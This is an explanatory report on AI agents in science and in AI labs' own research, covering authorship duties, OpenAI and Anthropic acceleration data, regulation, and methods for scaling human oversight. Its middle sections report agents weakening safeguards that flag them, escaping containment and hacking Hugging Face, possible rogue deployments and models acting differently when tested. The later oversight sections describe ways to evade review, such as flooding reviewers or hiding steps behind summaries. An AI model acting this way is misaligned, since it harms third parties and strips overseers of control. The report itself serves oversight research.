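Scientists are using AI to write more papers and grant applications, as Google DeepMind notes, so referees find it harder to check results and spot the most important work. arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computing post papers before formal review, has had to act before these problems are solved. It limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 1, 2026. The limit would not stop a rise in the number of people who each submit one or two papers, and co-authors may be able to get around it by taking turns submitting.

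STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make authors show that they understand their work. Under its experimental rules for 2027, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and referees may use AI.

The rules on openness and videos may help referees use their time better. People might hesitate to submit a dubious paper if their names will be publicly attached to it, and if the explanation in the video is confused, a referee can learn a lot from watching a few minutes of it.

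Numerical limits are crude because they apply regardless of quality. A careful group with three good results in October would have had to hold one back or find another submitter, while someone with two worthless papers could post both. STOC's video requirement is closer to what is needed, since a person can meet it only by spending time on the work. It tests whether the author understands the argument but not whether the data are real, so a conference would get more from requiring the logs for experimental papers.

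### Who answers for the result

When a false result gets past the checks, someone has to correct it and explain what happened. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarises an essay in the centre's bioethics journal, the Hastings Center Report, which warns of a "responsibility gap". If researchers rely heavily on agents, no one may be clearly responsible when errors, biased output or fabricated information cause harm. The essay suggests that institutions may need specialists to validate AI-assisted work, and it suggests strict limits on automating decisions such as awarding grants or approving papers for publication.

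Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, would hold human authors responsible for work done with these agents. They distinguish between causing something and being morally responsible for it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a shop, the child caused the damage, but we blame the parent who should have been watching. They compare research agents to the child because current systems do not understand moral duties or have any inner motivation to follow them. They therefore agree with the journals that refuse to list AI systems as authors, and they would not call an agent a "scientist" either.

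They give human authors three duties:

- Oversee the agent closely throughout the research, as they would a graduate student who is likely to make mistakes.
- Disclose what the agent did, along with technical details such as its name and version.
- Answer for the work after publication by responding to questions, sharing data and correcting errors.

The EU's living guidelines take a similar position on responsibility. The A-Lab's makers eventually carried out the third duty by re-analysing their patterns and correcting the paper, which they could do because they knew the chemistry. An author who had only approved an agent's draft might not have been able to tell whether Palgrave was right.

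One objection is that an agent might do nearly all the work, so no person would have contributed enough to qualify as an author. Resnik and colleagues reply that people should then contribute more, preferably from the start, for instance by auditing the data or reproducing an experiment. This would give readers more reason to trust the paper. It would also remove much of the saving that made the agent attractive, but they accept that loss for the sake of rigour.

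The scientist is the only person who can be held responsible for an agent's fabrication. That may seem harsh, since universities do not usually hold a professor fully responsible for a student's misconduct, but in that case the university can discipline the student.

American federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct when someone acted recklessly, even without intending to deceive. Resnik and colleagues argue that using AI for research without reviewing its output is reckless. They admit that such a case would be unprecedented and that institutions need guidance on where negligence ends and recklessness begins.

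The invented datasets in Shah's tests show why that line will be hard to draw. An author who submitted the paper unread would clearly be reckless under this standard, but another might read every word and still miss the substitution because they never opened the code, where it was visible. Until institutions say whether reviewing an agent's output includes checking its code and logs, the second author can't know what the duty requires. If it does, developers will have to provide logs that a person can read in a reasonable time.

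Authors also need the skill to recognise a bad result. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) revives psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. Operators who only watch a machine lose the skills they need when it fails, even though they are there to handle those failures. In a self-driving laboratory, experienced researchers can draw on years of bench work, but their students may never get that experience.

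Palgrave and Schoop caught the A-Lab's errors because they knew what a sound refinement looks like and which compounds chemists had already made. A university that wants its staff to take responsibility for AI agents' work will have to keep teaching students to analyse diffraction patterns by hand, even when software does it faster.

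## AI systems that do AI research inside the companies that build them

Outside chemists could challenge the A-Lab's results because its makers had published the X-ray patterns behind them. The companies that build the most capable AI models now hand much of their research to AI agents and publish little of it. Using an AI system only within the company that developed it is called internal deployment. Most checks on laboratory research don't apply to this research, because there is no DNA order to screen, no organism for a biosafety committee to consider and usually no manuscript for a referee to review.

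A researcher or an AI agent tests a change to one part of a model's training by training a small version and measuring whether it has improved. These experiments are computer programs with no physical processes to wait for, so an agent can start many at once, and the main limit is computing power. The changes that work go into the company's next main model, which then runs the next round of experiments. Researchers call this process, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, recursive self-improvement (RSI).

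An AI agent that introduces a flaw into a training run could pass that flaw on to its successor, which may also have the job of looking for flaws. By contrast, Adam's mistaken conclusion about one yeast gene did not make Adam worse at studying the next one.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, has the most detailed public figures. In October, the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human help along the way. In March, they completed 23%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

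These averages combine very different success rates. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, which is itself a kind of supervision. They succeeded unaided only 25% of the time at a core engineering job, writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

The November comparison used an updated version of a method that OpenAI had described in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). In the earlier version, an AI classifier judged whether an agent had succeeded at each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

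The main weakness of these figures is that researchers chose which tasks to hand over. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that those choices may have changed between March and October. If researchers had learned which tasks suit an agent, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If they had started handing over harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes is reasonable for measuring success, but a supervisor should worry most about those tasks.

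Even so, agents are clearly doing a lot more of the work. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from more than $600 in mid-August. At the 90th percentile, the October figure was $23,000. Part of the increase may come from a shift to more expensive models, and OpenAI does not pay list prices.

By mid-August, the research organisation was already using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. A researcher with an average share of those agents who spent an hour a day checking them would have less than two and a half minutes for each hour an agent ran.

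### The research intern and the researcher

In the September report, OpenAI also said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

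The definition of an intern sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction the system may receive. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model. In King's classification, the intern is therefore an agentic scientific system, while the system planned for 2028 might qualify as an AI scientist.

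Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development. That description was fair in 2026, but the company is working to make people less central.

### What the agents work on

Researchers often expect "taste", or judgement about which experiment to run, to be among the last things AI takes over. OpenAI's use of its agents fits that expectation so far. For the September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a published scheme that divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Every kind of work grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably after that.

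The small share for high-level planning is weak evidence that agents are bad at choosing experiments, because researchers may not ask them to choose. A decision also takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, so counting output makes planning look rarer than it is.

The agents have also changed how people work with each other. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers who needed help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. This saves time, but the sessions also gave a second person the chance to notice anything odd.

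In a survey that OpenAI published in November, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents, EconoTimes reports. The question was hypothetical and no one had to give anything up, but the answers suggest that a supervisor who wanted to pause the agents would meet resistance.

Outsiders can seldom measure any of this themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, the estimated time for that day's output exceeded 24 hours. But the analysis covers only one product, whose code happens to be public, and it measures engineering output, which may be a poor guide to research progress.

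### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had much closer access to the research. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the numbers.

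METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of a benchmark index, whose scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

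Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because the low end of METR's range is close to no acceleration, but the central estimate is still a serious concern. If a company makes two years of progress in one, a three-month safety review covers twice as much change as it used to.

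### What supervisors can see

Four kinds of evidence are available to the people who supervise these agents.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Which commands an agent ran and which files and computers it used | Far too long for people to read in full |
| Written reasoning | What the agent was apparently trying to do, and why | May be an incomplete or misleading account |
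| Test results | How the agent behaves in staged situations | It may behave differently in real work |
| Samples of work | Whether selected code or experiments are sound | Likely to miss anything rare |

AI systems produce so many logs that companies have other models read many of them. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or restrain those models through written instructions. An AI monitor can read every log, but it may share weaknesses with the system it watches.

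Test results can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested, because its good behaviour is then weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. This problem may get worse as models improve. OpenAI warned in September that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that it could not assume safety work would keep pace.

AI agents that write code inside an AI company may be able to change the software that monitors them, whereas a robot in a biology lab can't change the biosafety committee's rules. OpenAI disclosed on October 20 that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI systems, according to EconoTimes. An AI company therefore has to decide which parts of its own code its agents may change, and have someone check that the restriction holds.

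The most serious known failure happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their containment environment during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. Without being told to, they also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges this and explains that the models had reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full abilities.

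These agents were taking a test, not doing AI research, but they worked inside the same research environment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own account is that it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the account of the delay is right, people could have stopped the agents but didn't know they needed to.

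Earlier in the year, METR had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

### The companies' own rules

Each leading developer has a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These policies began mostly as conditions for releasing a model, but they increasingly cover internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

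OpenAI has also proposed an earlier check. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. Such a requirement would work as an approval gate on training, where an agent's research has its effect.

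OpenAI's response to the July attack shows that a company can restrict its own AI research without waiting for a regulator. On July 20, it shut down the service that trained its models and brought it back under tighter restrictions, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. In August, it moved its Astra model into more secure environments because of its possible hacking ability. Over the next week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of what this freed. Restricting one model therefore barely slowed the research as a whole, which matters to anyone who hopes to gain time through such restrictions.

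Anthropic publishes risk reports that include a section on automated research, and METR has reviewed two of them. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and other flaws. In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

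### The law on internal use

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the clearest American law on the subject. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

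A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers but injured nobody might meet neither condition.

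This may help explain why the caption of California's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Those laws are much older and broader, and they let the state act after something has gone wrong, but they do not tell a company in advance what monitoring is enough.

In Europe, companies can use a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to assess severe risks from their most capable models throughout each model's life, including during development. Loss of control is one of those risks, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of these models within five days.

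The code's main weakness here is that a company doesn't have to give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model until it puts the model on the market. By then, the company's agents could have used the model for months of research. Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

| Rule | Does it reach internal use? | Who sees the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
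| A company's safety framework | Yes, on the company's terms | The company, and any outsiders it invites |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, expressly | The state gets confidential summaries; the public gets the framework |
| EU code of practice | Partly, with the full report due by market release | The AI Office |

None of these rules requires a company to get outside approval for an experiment or a training run. The auditors promised under the White House Accord could look at internal research, but that pledge is voluntary too.

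### Who should check

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued for outside oversight before most of these events. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argued that a company could automate its research and pull far ahead without anyone outside noticing. People might then lose control of the systems, or a small group might use them to gain enormous power. The Apollo team wanted safety frameworks to cover internal use, with rules on who may use an internal system and for what, and wanted companies to share information with governments and plan jointly for emergencies.

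The July attack strengthened this argument, because the harm reached a company that had no part in the tests. Competition is another reason for outside checks. A developer that pauses its agents falls behind one that doesn't, and the people who make that decision work for a company that wants to be first.

Companies have good reasons to keep much of the oversight in-house. Their engineers understand the systems best and can shut down a training service the same day, which no agency could do. Every outsider with access to an unreleased model could also leak or lose it. Openness can help other developers move faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redactions protect Anthropic's business, but someone worried about the speed of AI progress might also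 want them.

Readers can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called a speedup above two plausible. The public sentence was defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it sounded more certain than the company was. Outsiders know this only because METR had seen both versions.

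The companies accept some outside checks. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI believes the law should require developers to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. On the day California sued it, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to Mills (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*.

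Who controls the access is still unsettled. METR's findings are more credible because it took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic invited it and decided which confidential details it could publish. In the California case, the Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public blog posts and redacted documents. SB 53 already provides a confidential channel to the state, but the company writes the summaries that go through it. Legislators could require an outside evaluator's unredacted findings to go through the same channel, which would let the state see the evidence behind a conclusion such as METR's without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

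## The 2026 Singapore Consensus and ways to scale human oversight

People who check AI agents, whether inside or outside a company, have more to read than they have time for. In 2026 an international group of researchers agreed on some principles for dealing with this, as part of the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, about a year after a similar meeting produced an earlier version. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The steering committee includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Other contributors work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, or at government AI institutes in the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea.

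The 2026 Singapore Consensus is not binding. It describes itself as a scientific consensus on research priorities, not a policy document. Its principle on human oversight comes from a companion report on AI agents, which draws on published research, developers' own documentation and existing government frameworks, and describes its findings as exploratory. The result is good evidence of what American and Chinese experts can agree on, but weak evidence that the practices work.

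### Decisions at defined points

According to the companion report, people can't approve every action of an agent that carries out long, complex tasks, so they should make decisions at points fixed in advance. Checks should be stricter when an action is riskier, more sensitive or impossible to undo. For example, a robot could mix two harmless salts unsupervised but would need approval each time it opened a vial of live virus. As an agent proves reliable, the organisation using it can relax the approval requirements.

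Developers should build agents that can pause and ask for a decision. The organisation that uses the agent, such as a laboratory, should choose which kinds of oversight to combine. If agents pass tasks to one another across several organisations, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the oversight consistent. This is awkward for a cloud laboratory, because the customer may run that software while the laboratory owns the robots.

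The principle covers approval before an action, live monitoring, review in batches and review with help from AI. A laboratory can also check a random sample, have software flag risky work and audit the records afterwards.

### Approval gates and batches

At an approval gate, the agent shows a person what it is about to do and why, and the system records the person's decision before the agent continues. Singapore's IMDA recommends gates for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour by the agent, and at limits the user has set.

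Adding approval gates can make a laboratory less safe if reviewers get so many requests that they stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical guards on the same coding agent. One sends its reviewer five approval requests, and the reviewer reads each carefully. The other sends hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit, and a malicious action gets through.

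*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before anything visibly goes wrong. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect some attackers to wear reviewers down on purpose, or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. A laboratory can look for saturation by recording how long each approval takes, since a reviewer who approves a 40-step protocol in three seconds has not checked it.

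In batch review, a person accepts or rejects a whole group of experiments at once. Software first groups experiments that use the same materials and protocol, summarises the range of each ingredient and picks out the extremes. In the Ginkgo project, reviewing by plate instead of by recipe would have cut the work from 984 hours to 80.

One approval can cover a whole campaign, as in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, where a researcher approves the limits once. In a test on a real instrument, the paper's agent chose the order of the measurements, noticed when samples had failed to transfer, and identified the best of several oxidants. A separate analysis produced the same ranking of the oxidants.

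An agent that sorts its own experiments into batches and summarizes them controls what the reviewer sees, and a summary can hide one odd experiment. The laboratory's own software should therefore do the sorting and summarizing. If the agent does write summaries, someone should compare them with the raw logs of its actions, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends.

### Random checks and flags: an example

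Random sampling and risk-based flagging both send only some experiments to a reviewer, but they catch very different things. In a hypothetical example, an AI scientist proposes 10,000 experiments, five of which are hazardous, but nobody knows which five.

For a random check, the laboratory draws 500 experiments after the AI scientist has submitted its designs, and experts read each one in full. Each hazardous experiment has a 5% chance of landing in the sample and a 95% chance of escaping it. The chance that the sample contains at least one is:

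1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

More than three times out of four, the experts would find nothing and might conclude that all 10,000 were safe. They would have to read about 4,500 experiments to have a 95% chance of finding even one hazard. Random checks are much better at finding common faults. If 2% of the experiments lacked a proper control, the sample of 500 would contain about ten of them.

In risk-based flagging, software scores every experiment, perhaps by comparing its organisms and reagents with lists of dangerous ones, and sends those with high scores to a reviewer. If the filter flags 90% of hazardous experiments and 2% of harmless ones, reviewers receive about 204 experiments, with an average of 4.5 hazards and 200 false alarms. They read less than half as many experiments as in the random check and see 18 times as many hazards.

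This result holds only if the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the AI scientist's, and they may not be. If the AI scientist's safety training makes it drop any experiment it recognises as dangerous, the five hazardous experiments are still on the list because it did not recognise them. A filter that runs on the same language model, or learned from the same data, may well miss them too. Even if the laboratory correctly measured the 90% on dangerous experiments that people wrote for the test, the figure could still be wrong for the ones this system proposes.

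| Method | Experiments that people read | Hazards among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 500 | 0.25 |
| Filter with no shared blind spot | 204 | 4.5 |
| Filter that cannot recognise two of the five hazards | 203 | 2.7 |
| Filter that cannot recognise any of the five | 200 | 0 |
| The same blind filter, plus a random check of 500 unflagged experiments | 700 | 0.26 |

If the filter stops catching hazards altogether, the number of flagged experiments falls only from 204 to 200, so reviewers would not notice the failure from their workload. Only the random check of unflagged experiments could expose it, with a chance of about 23%. That chance increases over time if the laboratory repeats the check in every campaign and investigates each hazard it finds.

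*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the American food assistance programme SNAP, also supports combining the two methods. It compared reviewing only AI-flagged cases with combining flagging and ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target with flagging alone and 25 with the combination. Even when the AI flagged all the errors it was able to detect, only 21 met the target with flagging alone, because it could not detect some kinds of error. The results come from a model with assumed error rates, but the same limit applies to AI flagging in a laboratory.

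### AI reviewers

A more ambitious filter is an AI model that reads each design or paper and lists its concerns for a person to examine. Tests suggest that such models are useful but miss many errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted into AI papers. When it checked 60 published papers for real mistakes, it reported 316, and people confirmed 263 of them (83%). People are more likely to keep reading the reports if most of the problems are genuine than if they get 44 false alarms for each hazard, as in the invented example.

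Using several AI reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also add up when a laboratory pools several reviewers.

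All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI models that check clinical notes. The paper tested five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, but none made the models reliable at noticing missing information.

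This could be a serious weakness in a laboratory, where a plan may be dangerous because it leaves out a step, such as treating the waste or checking the containment. If the laboratory requires every plan to include an entry for waste treatment, ordinary software can reject any plan without one, but a person still has to judge whether the entry makes sense.

Two AI reviewers that each miss 10% of hazards would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. If they miss the same hazards, the second one adds little except cost and false alarms. A laboratory should therefore use a reviewer and an AI scientist from different developers, and test both on the same known hazards to see whether they miss the same ones.

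### How well people catch errors

All of these methods eventually rely on a person to notice flaws in what they are shown. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this ability in 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used an AI agent to complete six programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a flaw that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a flaw that they missed in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

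Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden flaws, or 39%. They were usually unaware of the flaws they missed. In 34 of the 43 failed cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Time spent on a task was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the flaw and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

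Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden flaws and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that a laboratory should choose reviewers for their knowledge of chemistry or biology rather than for how often they use AI tools.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true drop could be much smaller. Participants improved from 28% on the first three tasks to 51% on the last three. They had seen their results in between, although practice may explain some of the gain.

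A third of the tasks in that study had a hidden flaw. Hazards in a laboratory should be far rarer, and people are worse at spotting rare things. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students labelled pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those.

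Taking a majority vote made this slightly worse. If each reviewer is right with probability p, and their judgements are independent, a majority of three is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote of three reviewers is more accurate than a single reviewer only when p, each reviewer's chance of being right, is above one half. For the cancerous cells, p was about 0.489, so a majority of three would be right about 48.4% of the time. A laboratory can avoid this problem by letting any one reviewer stop an experiment, but this leads to more false alarms.

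In the invented example, only about one in 45 flagged experiments is hazardous, so hazards are much rarer than the cancerous cells were. If the reviewers also missed half of the hazards they saw, they would stop about 2.2 of the five, rather than the 4.5 that the filter had found. Biosafety officers are experts and may do much better than students, but a laboratory shouldn't assume so without testing them.

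Epping and colleagues also found ways to reduce the misses. In a field experiment, 290 people labelled medical images on a platform where users compete for small prizes. Each person judged at least 200 images and was told immediately whether they were right on a third of them. Of the rest, 20% showed cancerous cells. When half of the images with feedback were cancerous, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

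Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. The researchers averaged nine people's probabilities for each picture and used the known answers to correct for people's tendency to guess too low. In the group whose known pictures were 20% cancerous, this cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

A laboratory could copy this by mixing test designs into the reviewers' queue. If a third of the queue were tests, as in the field experiment, reviewers would see about 102 fake experiments, half of them hazardous, alongside the 204 flagged ones. This would increase their work by half. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests using missed test items to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. The laboratory would also need to ensure that the robots could never run a test design that someone had approved by mistake.

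Better displays may help less than their designers hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. People using the existing display, which lists the agent's steps, missed small but important errors. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions let them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Faster review is useful, but the extra confidence is a drawback if reviewers are no more accurate.

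Professional training doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. According to epocrates, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

### Earned autonomy and the power to stop

Under earned autonomy, a laboratory starts by requiring approval for every experiment of a certain kind. It records how often reviewers reject or correct the agent's plans, lifts the requirement once the record is good enough, and restores it if something goes wrong. This saves reviewers from repeatedly approving work that an agent does well. Anthropic has found that experienced users of its agents approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt the agents more often, so relaxing approval requirements doesn't necessarily mean that people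 stop paying attention.

A clean record is weak evidence about rare hazards. In the invented example, one experiment in 2,000 is hazardous. At that rate, an agent has an 86% chance of completing 300 experiments without a single hazard, even if reviewers would catch any that occurred. Reviewers would have to check about 6,000 experiments in a row without finding a hazard to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 2,000. Earned autonomy therefore suits work in which mistakes are frequent and do little harm. For work with dangerous pathogens, the laboratory should keep requiring human approval however good the record looks.

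The record also applies only to a particular model doing a particular kind of work. If the developer updates the model, or the agent moves from enzymes to viruses, the laboratory has to start a new record. An agent that recognises when people are watching could earn a good record and then behave differently without supervision.

When people no longer approve each step, they depend on the audit trail and the power to stop the system. The laboratory has to store the trail where the agent can't alter it, and someone has to examine it regularly and be able to suspend the work. The Singapore Consensus companion report recommends that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using controls the agent can't tamper with. Reversal is the hard part in a laboratory because software can't undo physical steps such as mixing two reagents.

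Audits come too late to stop an incident such as the July attack on Hugging Face. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that supervision after the event no longer manages risk effectively when AI systems act on their own. Regulators usually assume that the people they hold responsible can foresee and control the risks, and autonomous systems weaken both assumptions. Reed and colleagues studied online platforms, data protection, finance and the EU AI Act, not laboratories, but a biosafety committee that follows up once a year has much the same problem.

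Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion about the AI Act. They consider its oversight duties ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people, and doubt that occasional monitoring equips regulators to intervene. Software that suspends a run when it reaches its approved limits can shorten the delay before someone intervenes.

Several organisations may each hold part of the record. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* warns that responsibility becomes diffuse when agents act across institutions, including for failures that involve more than one institution. A cloud laboratory's contract should therefore specify who keeps the combined log and who can order the robots to stop. Outsiders will also need access to that log to close the verification gap.

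### What scientists want to check

Scientists who use an AI agent want to check more than whether its answers are right. Ai2, a research institute that builds open AI models and tools for science, interviewed 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, groups their concerns into five aspects of trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

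Many of them would welcome agents for slow work such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. Several said they check AI-generated answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle mistakes in confident answers, and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. A researcher may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened. A correct result could still be unacceptable if the agent had read confidential patient data to get it.

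Some of them were excited about faster progress, and others worried about what would be left for human scientists to do. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach future students.

The 17 people, whom Ai2 found through a network from its earlier surveys, can't represent scientists in general, but their answers are useful for deciding what to test. Ai2 proposes that scientists help design benchmarks for research agents. One might test whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence in the literature, and another whether a coding agent opens files it has no permission to use. Both would examine the agent's conduct as well as its answers, and the first would target the omissions that are hardest for AI reviewers to detect.

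### Disagreement over the human role

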